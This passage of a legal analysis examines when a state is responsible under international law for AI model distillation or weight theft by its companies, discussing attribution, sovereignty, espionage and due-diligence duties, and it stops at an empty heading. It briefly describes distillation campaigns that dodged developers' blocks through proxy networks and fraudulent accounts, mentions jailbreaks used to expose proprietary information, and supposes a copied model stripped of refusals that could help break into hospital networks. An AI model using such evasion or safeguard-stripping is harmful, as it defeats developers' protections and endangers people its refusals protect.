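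The disagreement between the two courts would make little difference for AI companies. The Appeals Chamber applied the overall control test only to groups with a military organization. For individuals and other groups, it required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards. A software company would fall into the second category, so S would gain little on instructions or control even if the International Court of Justice adopted *Tadić*.

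The scale or danger of the copying does not entitle S to a looser test either. Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, the Court should assess control over the whole body of operations. The Court refused, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise. S might make the same argument about distillation, which can also involve many separate acts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. S would not need to prove a separate order for each exchange, since one instruction can cover a whole campaign. But it would have to prove that a government gave that instruction, and the number of exchanges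 is not evidence that it did.

### From awareness to an order

A government can be involved in private copying to very different degrees. The table sets them out from the weakest to the strongest.

| H's involvement | Example | Is L's copying H's act under Article 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Officials learn that L is collecting M's answers | No |
| Tolerance | Officials could stop L but leave it alone | No, although their inaction is H's own conduct |
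| General encouragement | A national plan recommends distillation | No |
| Subsidy | H pays for L's chips and electricity | No, unless the money is tied to the copying |
| Contract for a model | A ministry orders a model with certain abilities | Only if the contract calls for copying, openly or in effect |
| Order to copy a named model | A ministry tells L to distill M | Yes |

Copying becomes attributable to the state when the state, and not just the company, has chosen it. This follows from the Court's principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. Money and official approval make copying easier, and L might never have tried it without them, but L still decided whether to copy and whom to copy from.

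Subsidies can come close to making the copying attributable to the state. General support was not enough in *Nicaragua*, but the result could be different if H offered a grant only to labs that agreed to distill one of five listed foreign models. L could decline the grant, but if it accepts, it has taken on a task that H defined.

The contract is the hardest case. Suppose H's defense ministry orders a model that can find software flaws as well as M does, for delivery in six months, and L meets the deadline by distilling M. The ministry's instruction to build a model was lawful and did not mention copying. If L could have done the work through its own research, the copying was L's decision, and S's claim would probably fail. But if the ministry knew that no lab in H could meet the specification without M's outputs, the copying looks like part of the mission. The payment terms could also show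 what the ministry ordered. If it pays only when the new model reproduces M's answers to a thousand test questions, it has in effect ordered a copy.

No court has applied Article 8 to a procurement contract for an AI model, so these are arguments from the Commission's general test. The conclusions at the two ends of the table are much more secure. Private conduct is attributable to the state if the state is proven to have ordered the very act complained of, but not merely because the state knew about it.

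### The encouragement reported in 2026

The public evidence about China supports a finding of general encouragement. The policy package of January 2026 recommended distillation, and the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne describes its purpose as making AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing. A company that writes factory software could follow that advice by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one, so the advice does not require an American teacher model.

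The dates also count against treating the package as an instruction. Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The American agencies date the Chinese campaigns from late 2024 at the latest. Companies cannot have done any of this on instructions published in January 2026. The alleged distillation of Fable 5 for Kimi K3 did come later, but by then the practice was well established and the companies had commercial reasons to continue. The NSA, CISA and FBI point out in their advisory that distillation shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs.

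The advisory also says that the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers and sending requests through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. Just Security describes a single commercial proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. This takes considerable organization, but nothing in either account suggests that a ministry was behind it. If officials had paid the intermediaries, or had assigned a different American model to each Chinese lab, the United States would have a serious claim under Article 8. The agencies have alleged only likely awareness, the weakest form of involvement in the table.

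A government may still have given instructions privately, and the effective control test favors governments that avoid putting their orders in writing. An international court can draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, but it would need evidence pointing to an order for this copying. Evidence that the government approved of the industry's success would not be enough.

### The semiconductor panel

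In trade law, a government's encouragement of private firms has sometimes been enough to make the state responsible for what they do. The leading case is *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), which a panel decided under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization's rules. Japan had promised the United States in 1986 to monitor the prices of its chip exports. Its trade ministry then asked Japanese chipmakers not to sell abroad below cost, including to buyers in Europe. The European Economic Community complained that Japan was restricting exports, which Article XI of the GATT forbids. Japan replied that no law stopped companies from selling below cost and that the firms were following their own interests.

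The panel found against Japan. Article XI covers restrictions made through quotas, licenses or "other measures", and the panel held that a measure need not be legally binding. It asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply, and whether the scheme depended essentially on government action. It found that both conditions were met. The ministry had made repeated direct requests, required exporters to report their prices, monitored individual companies' costs and prices, and issued supply and demand forecasts. Together these put heavy pressure on the companies to comply, although they were formally free not to.

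The panel could go further than Article 8 because it did not have to attribute the chipmakers' pricing to Japan. The ministry was an organ of the state, so its requests and monitoring were already Japan's conduct, and the panel only had to decide whether that conduct restricted exports. There was also a practical reason to include informal pressure. If Article XI covered only binding orders, a government could use informal meetings with companies to obtain the same restriction it had promised not to impose.

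The case therefore shows that a treaty can prohibit government encouragement itself, in which case attribution is easy, but it does not lower the threshold for attributing a private company's act. S would need a treaty rule against encouraging copying. Even then, the panel's second condition could be hard to meet in the 2026 dispute, since Chinese companies were distilling American models well before the January package and may well have continued without it.

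Even trade rules that address private conduct do not always cover a government's encouragement of it. The WTO's subsidies agreement applies when a government "entrusts or directs" a private body to provide support. In a 2005 dispute over Korean memory chips, the WTO Appellate Body cited the Commission's commentary on Article 8 and started from the presumption that private conduct is not attributable to the state. It held that entrusting or directing requires a more active role than encouragement, and that policy statements alone are not enough. On that reading, a national plan that only recommends distillation would not meet this test either.

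### Adoption and the Tehran embassy

Under Article 11, S can also connect H to the copying through what H did afterwards, even if S cannot prove that H had any part in L's conduct when it happened. The main authority is the International Court of Justice (1980) judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The United States brought the case that same month.

A few days before the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on students to step up their attacks on the United States. The Court held that such general declarations did not authorize the specific operation of invading the embassy. This is probably the closest the Court has come to ruling on general encouragement, and it decided against attribution even though the leader of a revolution was speaking to his own followers. Khomeini's later congratulations did not make the initial attack Iran's act either.

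On November 17, Khomeini decreed that the militants would keep the embassy and the hostages until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities complied with the policy and repeatedly endorsed it. In the Court's view, this approval, together with "the decision to perpetuate" the situation, turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state. For the earlier days, Iran was responsible because it had failed to protect the embassy.

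Under Article 11, the state must acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own. It may do this by words or behavior, but must do so clearly and unequivocally. The Commission chose this language to exclude ordinary expressions of support, because governments often approve of conduct without meaning to take responsibility for it. A state can also accept responsibility for conduct that it deplored and tried to prevent. If H apologized to S for L's theft and formally accepted responsibility for it, Article 11 could apply even though H never wanted the theft.

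Adoption can also be partial. H might take responsibility for the release of L's derivative while disowning how L obtained M. If the adoption is unqualified, there is good reason to apply it from the beginning of the conduct. The Commission cites the *Lighthouses* arbitration, in which the tribunal held Greece liable for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while it was still an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach.

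A finding that H adopted L's distillation of M establishes only that the distillation is attributable to H. If H was free to distill M, it commits no wrong by declaring L's distillation its own.

Article 11 can be especially useful when a state is suspected of giving secret instructions. In May 1960, a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and later flew him to Israel. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's complicity. The Commission thought that the men might have been acting on Israel's instructions, but noted that a state's later adoption of private conduct can resolve such doubts. S can see what H does in public with the product, even if it never sees the order that H's ministry gave L.

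### Praise, purchase and military use

Suppose S sends H the access logs and formally notifies it that L distilled M. H's prime minister then praises L's model, a ministry buys a license for it and the army installs it in its planning systems.

The praise is only approval, which falls short of adoption. A speech celebrating L's achievement may not even mention how L achieved it, and a general endorsement of distillation does not identify any particular conduct. China's reply in September 2026 was even further from adoption, because its Commerce Ministry defended distillation but called the American allegations groundless, thereby denying the conduct instead of acknowledging it as China's own.

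Buying the model goes further than words alone, but H could say that it bought a product and took no responsibility for how L made it. The *Nikolić* decision (2002) of the Yugoslavia tribunal offers some support. Unknown men had seized the accused in Yugoslavia and taken him across the border to Bosnia, where he came into the custody of SFOR, the NATO-led peacekeeping force. Using Article 11 as guidance, the judges found that SFOR and the prosecution had become the "mere beneficiary" of his capture and had not adopted the illegal conduct behind it by accepting the result. The analogy is imperfect because SFOR was a multinational force, not a state, and the transfer was fortuitous. A ministry that had arranged in advance to buy whatever L managed to copy could not say that it had benefited by chance. In that case, however, S should look for evidence of instructions under Article 8.

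Military use is the strongest of the three, and it has some basis in fact. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has documented dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. US officials have also alleged that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. These claims appear in an article that uses them to show a security risk and argues for sanctions. They are weaker as evidence for attributing the copying to the state. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so an army supplier could build on R1 without DeepSeek's involvement. And a company that willingly helps the army may not have acted for the state when it trained the model.

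S could answer with the Tehran case, in which Iran turned a private seizure to its own purposes and kept it going. H's army likewise continues to benefit from L's copying after a formal warning. But the embassy was still occupied when Khomeini issued his decree, whereas L had finished copying before the army installed the model. Article 14, in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), distinguishes a breach that continues from a completed breach whose effects continue. A derivative in use looks more like a continuing effect. S's argument would be stronger if a treaty forbade possession of the derivative, because possession continues.

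Buying or deploying the model after notice is probably not adoption of the copying. H would have to take over the copying itself. Suppose L is still collecting M's answers when S complains, and H's government announces that the collection will continue until S lifts its restrictions on chip exports. That would be very close to Khomeini's decree, because H would be keeping L's collection going to serve its own policy.

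S may not need Article 11 to complain about military use. The army is an organ of H, so installing and running the derivative are H's acts from the start. If a treaty prohibits the parties from using unauthorized derivatives of M, S can base its claim on the deployment without establishing who was responsible for the distillation. Without such a rule, the deployment is still attributable to H but is not a breach.

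### Weights stolen by the state and used by the company

Suppose H's security service breaks into the developer's network in S, copies M's weights and gives them to L. L then fine-tunes them and sells access to the result. The service is an organ of H, so both the theft and the handover are H's acts. Whether the theft broke a rule of international law is a separate question. L's fine-tuning and sale can be attributed to H only if they have their own link to H, as in the case where a bribed official supplied the weights.

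The outcome depends on what the service asked the company to do and how far it took part in the training. If an officer hands over the file and asks for a version that can write malicious code for the service, L fine-tunes on H's instructions, and the training is H's act. The later sale of a commercial version may not be H's act, because nobody asked for it. If the service also lends L its computers and engineers, and those engineers run the training, S could rely on effective control too. S's case is weakest if an officer passes on the file without comment, for instance to repay a favor, and takes no further interest in it.

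Suppose S can prove the handover but not the conversation. It would argue that the handover is itself enough evidence of an instruction, since an AI company could do little with a rival's weights except run them, study them or train on them. H would cite *Nicaragua*, where the contras' violations were not attributed to the United States even though it had supplied weapons and training. But the United States armed the contras to fight, and the acts in dispute were abuses that they could have committed without its control. If a security service gives stolen weights to a company that makes models, further training is an obvious purpose. A court could reasonably infer an instruction from that, especially if the service chose L for its skill in fine-tuning. It could also decide that supplying the means is never enough by itself, and the existing cases do not settle the point.

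If S cannot attribute the copying to H, it cannot rely on complicity instead. Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding a wrongful act only when it aids another state. The ILC Articles contain no equivalent rule for help given to a private company, so S would need a primary rule that forbids the help itself, such as a treaty ban on transferring stolen weights.

H may still have to pay for some of what L did. Article 31 requires a state that commits a wrongful act to make full reparation for the injury it causes. If the theft or the handover was wrongful, S could claim that it caused the losses from L's product, without attributing the fine-tuning to H. H would reply that L's free decision to train and sell the model broke the chain of causation. That argument would be hard to sustain if the purpose of the theft was to help L build a product. It would be stronger if L waited five years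 and combined M's weights with a great deal of its own work.

H's conduct after the handover could also matter. The International Law Commission notes that responsibility can rest on an action and an omission together. If H stole the weights, it knows where they came from and who has them. If it then lets L publish the derivative, it can hardly claim that it lacked the information to act. S would still need a rule that required H to step in.

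## Whether copying by a state breaks any rule

Suppose S has proved that H's intelligence service took M's weights, or that a ministry in H ordered L to distill M, so the copying is attributable to H. S must still identify an obligation to S that H broke. If no treaty covers M, that obligation must come from customary law. S could argue that H violated S's sovereignty or intervened in S's affairs, or that custom forbids states to spy for commercial gain.

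### Broken contracts and broken export laws

A ministry that distills M against the developer's terms of use has broken a contract. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, that is not in itself a breach of international law. A breach would require a further wrong, such as H's courts denying the developer a fair hearing.

The developer might prefer to sue in S, where H would probably claim immunity from foreign courts. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research center in Tallinn, cites an argument against immunity by Erika Häger and Carolina Dackö, writing for the law firm Mannheimer Swartling. They argue that espionage that infringes intellectual property resembles commercial activity, and immunity does not protect a state's commercial acts. If the developer won on this argument, it would have a judgment under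 S's law but would not have shown that H broke international law.

Export law leaves a similar gap. Suppose S requires a license to export M's weights, and a trading company in S sends them to H's ministry without one. S can prosecute the company and refuse to license anything else for H. But H never promised S to respect its license requirements, and because states are legally equal, S cannot create duties for H by passing a statute. Otherwise, H could bind S by passing a law against S's government fine-tuning any model built in H. The restriction binds H only if the two states have agreed to it, as in a control treaty.

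In *ELSI* (1989), a dispute between the United States and Italy over an American-owned factory in Palermo, the International Court of Justice held that a breach of domestic law does not necessarily amount to a breach of international law. The city's mayor had requisitioned the factory, and a higher Italian official later annulled the requisition as unlawful. The law breached in that case was Italy's own, whereas S would be relying on a foreign law that H had no part in making.

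### Sovereignty over a developer's servers

The argument that stealing weights is unlawful starts from S's authority over the computers in its territory, including private ones. If an officer of H walked into the developer's data center and copied M's weights onto a drive, most lawyers would say that H had violated S's sovereignty, even though the officer had damaged nothing. It seems arbitrary to reach a different result because the officer broke in over the internet from H.

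The African Union took the position in January 2024 that spying on data violates the sovereignty of the state where the servers stand, whether or not it causes harm, according to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024). France said in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state may be at least a breach of sovereignty. Iran said much the same in 2020 about unlawful intrusion into public or private systems. Under any of these positions, S would have a good claim against H for breaking into the developer's servers.

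Most of the experts convened for the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed. Rule 4 of the manual forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an essay on the dispute over the rule, calls the criteria for a violation perhaps the most operationally relevant legal issue in the field. To find a violation, the experts looked for the presence of a state's agent on the other state's territory, physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions.

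Copying weights from abroad usually involves none of these. The developer keeps its file, and its servers keep running. Training a commercial model is also not a governmental function. A report from Chatham House, a British research institute, uses the example of a state agent who hacks a foreign company's computer for a ransom to explore the limits of such functions. S might argue that protecting its companies is part of governing, but that would make almost any state hack of a private firm a violation. S would have a stronger claim if the break-in forced the developer to replace its servers, because the Tallinn experts agreed that the need for physical repair or replacement is enough. But that claim would be for the damage, so S would have no claim if the weights were copied without causing any.

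The facts of *Scenario 09* are close to a theft of weights. A military unit of one state hacks several technology companies in another and takes hundreds of terabytes of technical data, with help from a diplomat at the embassy and an employee of one of the companies. CCDCOE concludes that the diplomat might have violated the victim state's sovereignty by spying while on its territory, and that the employee might have too, if the spying state was responsible for what the employee did. It concludes that the military unit did not, because the unit operated from its own country. S therefore has a better claim if H recruits an engineer at M's developer to carry the weights out of the building than if H takes the same file remotely. Using H's embassy for the operation would also breach the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but the breach would be the misuse of the embassy rather than the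 copying of the model.

*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* criticizes this distinction. The general rule on sovereignty has traditionally not required harmful effects, so the paper argues that those who want such a requirement for cyber espionage have to show that the law has changed. This is a serious objection to the experts' reasoning, but states make customary law, and Canada, Germany and the Netherlands expressly endorse the manual's approach. Canada and Germany also exclude operations with negligible effects.

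The British government goes further and denies that any such rule exists. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific prohibition on cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervention, from the general principle of sovereignty. Later British statements have kept to that position. Chatham House explains that, on this view, a hack that falls short of intervention may be unfriendly but does not make the state responsible.

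The American position is less absolute but would complicate a US claim over stolen weights. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces a 2020 speech by Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, who said that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when it involves some "physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory". In 2021 the United States accepted that a cyber operation on another state's territory could sometimes be unlawful even if it did not amount to a use of force or intervention. It added that remote operations are not unlawful in themselves, and that this is clearest where they have little or no effect. China could cite both statements if the United States complained of a remote theft that left the developer's systems intact.

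S's claim is weaker still if H buys the weights from a criminal who has already stolen them. H has not entered any computer in S, and no established customary rule forbids a state from receiving stolen data. S would need to show that H commissioned the theft. The break-in would then be H's act, and S could again argue that it violated S's sovereignty.

### Intervention requires coercion

Britain and the United States accept that the rule against intervention applies to cyber operations. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state on matters which that state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

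H's theft has not forced S to do anything. S can keep its export controls, its subsidies and its plans for its AI industry, though they may now work less well. S could argue that the industry is central to its economy and defense, and that the theft undermines the policies it has chosen for both. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then British attorney general, said that cyber operations against a state's economic stability could amount to intervention if, for example, they disrupted the networks a government needs to run monetary policy or collect taxes. Unlike such disruption, copying a company's model leaves the government able to act, although the company loses its advantage over its rivals.

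The theft could become part of an intervention if H used the weights as a threat. Suppose H's government tells S that it will publish M's stolen weights unless S lifts its restrictions on chip exports. H is then threatening serious harm to change a policy that S is entitled to set. But economic pressure alone may not amount to unlawful intervention. The Court in *Nicaragua* did not regard the American trade embargo and cuts in aid as unlawful intervention, though the United States clearly meant them to hurt. S would have to explain why publishing the weights is worse, perhaps because criminals could use them to attack hospitals and power grids.

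### Spying for companies

S's last argument from customary law is that governments may spy for their own security but not to enrich their companies. The United States has promoted this distinction since at least 2011, and the legal scholar Russell Buchan has disputed the prevailing view that general international law treats both kinds of spying alike. A reasonable case for the distinction is that spying on an army can warn a government of an attack, while stealing a product design for a domestic manufacturer mostly moves money from one country's firms to another's.

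The distinction between economic and other espionage has not become law. Rule 32 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be, and the experts did not treat economic espionage differently. CCDCOE reports that the prevailing opinion is that customary international law does not prohibit economic espionage. A UN group of government experts left it out of the norms for state behavior in cyberspace that it published in July 2015. There is also no consensus that the WTO's intellectual-property agreement protects trade secrets against a foreign government's spies. Ney said of espionage in general that most countries have domestic laws against it, but no treaty prohibits it and many states practice it. This makes a new customary rule harder to prove.

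It would also be hard to classify the theft of an AI model as either commercial or security espionage. The same weights can be used to write advertising copy and to look for flaws in military software. If H's intelligence service steals M for the army and later gives L a copy, H will say that it was spying for its own security. S could cite the handover as evidence of a commercial purpose, but even if S proved that purpose, it would still need a customary rule that prohibits spying for commercial purposes.

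### Paid access under false names

Suppose H's ministry orders L to distill M, and L buys access through thousands of accounts in invented names. S might call this an unauthorized penetration, the term France uses, because the developer would have refused service if it had known who the customer was. Just Security suggests that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorized access to computers, may fit such conduct better than trade-secret law. It notes that whether extracted model outputs are trade secrets is a novel question.

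A prosecutor might succeed with that argument under S's law. As a claim about sovereignty, it is weak even under the French position, because L has not broken through any barrier. The developer's server answered a question from a paying account, as it does for other customers. The claim is weaker still under the Tallinn approach, because nothing stopped working. A flood of requests that knocked the service offline might qualify as a violation, but a distiller wants the service to keep running.

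The false names may even help H's case, because the Tallinn experts defined cyber espionage to include gathering information by cyber means under false pretenses, and espionage is not unlawful in itself. Using false names does not breach the rule of non-intervention either, because lying about who is paying for an account does not coerce S.

Some collection methods are closer to intrusion. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of jailbreaking models to "expose proprietary information". If a jailbreak only makes M produce text that it normally would not, the developer's server has still sent the answer. If L uses the account to exploit a software flaw and reach files on the server, that is an intrusion, and the arguments about stolen weights apply.

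### The 2015 commitment

The United States and China have addressed commercial cyber theft directly, but in a political pledge. In Washington in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Two months later, leaders of the G20 major economies affirmed at their summit in Antalya, Turkey, that no country "should conduct or support" such theft. The G20 text omits "knowingly", but its "should" is weaker than the "will" of the bilateral text.

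A political commitment can create expectations. Governments may instruct their agencies to follow it, and the other side can cite a violation when it imposes sanctions or expels diplomats. But it does not create an international obligation, so breaking it does not meet the second element of Article 2 of the ILC Articles. The injured state cannot claim reparation or take countermeasures based on the pledge alone. If the United States suspended a treaty obligation to China because China had broken the 2015 commitment, the United States would itself be in breach. CCDCOE warns that a state may incur responsibility if it takes countermeasures based on an unfounded view that another state broke the law.

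S could argue that a pledge like this is binding even though it is informal. The International Court of Justice has held that a joint communiqué or the minutes of a meeting can be a binding agreement, depending on the terms and the circumstances. But the White House published the 2015 commitment in a fact sheet on the visit, among plans for dialogues and cooperation, and neither text sets out consequences for a breach. A court would probably treat both pledges as political. They could still help to form a customary rule if states came to regard the conduct as legally forbidden and behaved accordingly. The Tallinn experts found no such rule in their manual, which was published more than a year after both pledges.

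The American response to an alleged breach also suggests that China's 2015 commitment was a political understanding. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing business information in a campaign that it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the conduct violated the commitment, but the case rested on American criminal law.

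### "Knowingly support" on the facts of 2026

Even as a political accusation, the 2015 wording fits stolen weights much better than distillation. If a Chinese agency hacked an American developer and gave the weights to a Chinese company to sell, that would be the kind of theft Obama and Xi described. No public evidence shows that this happened in the 2026 dispute.

The Chengdu meeting would help the United States prove knowledge of the distillation from July 2026 onward. For earlier months, the United States has only the security agencies' assessment that awareness was likely.

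Support is harder to show. In ordinary usage, a government supports conduct by helping it, not merely by failing to stop a company. The January policy package encouraged distillation only in general terms. The accusation would be much stronger if a ministry had learned of a particular distillation campaign and then paid for the computers that processed the model's answers.

The two governments would also disagree about what "theft" and "confidential" mean. A developer's hidden instructions to its model may be confidential business information, but an answer that any subscriber can buy is much less likely to be. China could also cite its July complaint that American companies distilled Chinese models, covered in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). If distillation were theft regardless of the means of access, the United States would have to answer for any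 support it knowingly gave those companies. The American case therefore depends on the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of blocks, which the United States would have to connect to the Chinese government.

### No pledge on distillation at Shenzhen

The public accounts of the Shenzhen summit on November 19, 2026, mention no commitment on distillation. The agreement on AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards was about weapons. He said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the trade talks "robust" but gave no specifics.

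The earlier summits of 2026 had not settled the matter either. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the leaders touched only lightly on AI in Beijing in May, and lists distillation attacks among the unresolved tensions. In September they agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, in addition to the planned channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. A government could use such a channel to complain about distillation, but the channel would not oblige the other side to stop. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

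### The strongest customary claim for each kind of copying

The table assumes that S can attribute the conduct in the left-hand column to H and that no treaty covers the model. H's conduct is easiest to defend when the weights were openly released, as those of GPT-oss-20b were, because a ministry that fine-tunes them has not intruded on anything.

| What H did | S's strongest customary claim | Its weakness |
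|---|---|---|
| Stole the weights | H violated S's sovereignty by breaking into servers on its territory | Many states and most Tallinn experts require more than remote copying, and Britain denies that the rule exists |
| Bought the weights from a thief | H violated S's sovereignty, if it commissioned the theft | A buyer who appears only afterwards has not entered S's servers |
| Distilled the model through paid access | H violated S's sovereignty by gaining access through deception | The developer's own server sent the answers, and nothing stopped working |
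| Fine-tuned openly released weights | None | The developer gave the weights to the public, and breaking its license would be a matter of private law |

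## The duty to stop known harm by private companies

Source state S may have a claim against home state H even if S cannot connect company L's copying to H's government. If H had a duty to stop L and did not make a proper effort, H has broken international law by its own inaction, even if none of L's acts count as H's.

*Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitration between the United States and Canada, is the classic example. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and timber in Washington State. The smelter was not a government body, and Canada had not ordered the pollution, but the arbitrators held that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's obligations to the United States. They also set out a detailed regime for limiting the fumes.

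### Attributing the failure to regulate

The International Court of Justice gave its clearest account of this kind of responsibility in a July 2025 opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The Court said that states must regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence, and that international law attributes to a state its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence" (para. 428). It was responding to some governments' argument that greenhouse gas emissions by private companies were not attributable to states. Under the Court's approach, a state might be responsible because it did not pass the laws necessary to limit private emissions, for example, and there is no need to decide whether the companies' conduct is attributable to it.

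The same reasoning would apply to AI companies if a rule obliged H to regulate them. S would complain that H's ministry opened no investigation or that H's legislature passed no law. Both bodies are organs of the state under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, so their failure to act would be attributable to H even though L's training run would remain L's own conduct. S would not need evidence, such as an email from a minister, that H instructed, directed or controlled L, as it would under Article 8.

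Under paragraph 409, such a duty is an obligation of conduct, so a state must make a proper effort but does not guarantee the outcome. The state is responsible if it "fails to take all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm. If L deceives competent inspectors and copies M, the copying alone does not mean that H has broken the duty.

Advisory opinions are not binding in the way judgments bind the parties to a case, but courts and governments give them great weight. In May 2026, the General Assembly described this one as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with it (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*).

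However, S could not rely on paragraph 428 alone. The Court was explaining how states can break climate obligations that it had already identified, and did not hold that states must regulate every harmful private business. S can use the Court's reasoning on attribution, but it must still show that L's conduct threatened a right that international law protects or a kind of harm that it protects against. S must also show that H knew of the threat, was able to act and did not take reasonable measures.

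### A right of S, or significant harm

The duty has a broad version and an environmental one. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The broad version could cover any subject, but S has to identify a right. The environmental version requires states to prevent activities in their territory from significantly damaging the environment of other states. S would not need to identify a separate right under this version, but it would have to explain how a language model relates to the environment.

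A court could extend the environmental version of this duty to AI models by analogy, though the International Law Commission has been cautious about such extensions. Its 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm cover hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border, only where the risk comes from their physical consequences. It is unclear whether storing a file of model weights on a server would qualify.

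The *Corfu Channel* version is harder to apply to a private company like L. Treaties and customary rules mostly bind states, so a company rarely violates a state's rights directly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* addresses this by applying the duty when the private conduct would have been wrongful if the territorial state had engaged in it and the conduct has serious adverse consequences for the other state.

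On that test, S's claims about copying by L have the same weaknesses as its claims about copying by H itself. If a ministry in H could distill M through paid accounts without breaking customary law, S can hardly argue that H must stop L from doing the same. S has a stronger claim if L's staff break into the developer's servers and copy the weights, though states disagree about whether remote copying violates sovereignty when it causes no damage.

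### Lost revenue

Suppose L's derivative is harmless but cheap, and it takes half of the developer's customers. S could point out that *Trail Smelter* was largely about private economic losses. The arbitrators referred to injury to "the properties or persons" in the other state, and the property was mostly farmland and trees. A model that cost billions to develop is also property, at least in the ordinary sense.

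However, the arbitrators compensated only losses that followed from physical damage to land. They rejected a United States claim for local businesses that had lost trade because the fumes had made their customers poorer, finding such losses too indirect, remote and uncertain. An AI developer could show a more direct connection, since L sells a competing product to the same customers. But losing customers to a competitor is an ordinary business risk, and S would have to explain why L's methods infringed S's rights under international law.

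The early cases on protecting foreigners do not fill that gap. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a presentation to the legal advisers of Council of Europe governments, cites the 1928 arbitral award in *Island of Palmas*, in which Max Huber held that a state's sovereignty over its territory carries a duty to protect other states' rights there, including the rights they may claim for their nationals. M's developer and its servers are in S. If the developer opened an office in H and a mob attacked it, S would have a good claim against H under this rule, but L's distillation takes place far from any such office.

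A broader duty would help S a great deal. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer who leads the International Law Commission's work on due diligence, asked in her presentation which specific rights trigger the duty. The announcement of a lecture she gave for LCIL, an international law center, includes the question of whether the Court has allowed for a customary duty not to harm the "rights and interests" of other states. S has an interest in the success of its AI industry, but if commercial interests were enough to trigger the duty, every government would have to restrain companies that hurt foreign rivals, and ordinary competition would become a matter for international courts.

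No court has held that customary law requires a state to protect a company's revenue, so H probably has no customary duty to protect the developer's. A very large loss might meet the Tallinn experts' requirement of serious consequences, but it would not give the developer's state a right to have that revenue protected. States can create such a right by treaty. The World Trade Organization case over the pirate broadcaster beoutQ, for example, depended on a treaty duty to police copyright piracy.

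### A derivative without safeguards

The argument changes if the derivative is dangerous. Suppose M is very good at finding flaws in software but refuses to help users break into hospital networks. L collects M's answers to technical questions and uses them to train a model that has much of M's skill but none of its refusals. L then announces that it will publish the new model's weights.

S is now complaining about a threat to its hospitals. If H itself shut down a hospital network in S, it would very likely violate S's sovereignty, since even the more cautious Tallinn experts accept that a loss of functionality can be enough. S therefore has a right it can invoke. The risk can be measured as the Court did in paragraph 275 of the climate opinion, by combining the probability of harm with its severity, so a fairly unlikely disaster can call for as much care as a likely nuisance.

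H would object that the danger is too remote. The fumes in *Trail Smelter* went straight from the chimney to the farms, whereas L's model would harm a hospital only if a criminal, perhaps in a third state, used it. S could reply that the duty to prevent harm is about risk, and that misuse is foreseeable when anyone can download a model with these abilities. But if criminals could already get three equally capable models without safeguards, L's release would add little to the risk, and S would need test results showing that L's model was significantly more dangerous.

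A claim based on danger also does not protect S's developer against copying. H's duty would be the same if L had trained an equally dangerous model from scratch, and L could solve the problem by adding safeguards while continuing to take the developer's customers. S would owe H the same care, so if M itself could easily be used against hospitals in H, H could ask what S had done about it.

### What H knew

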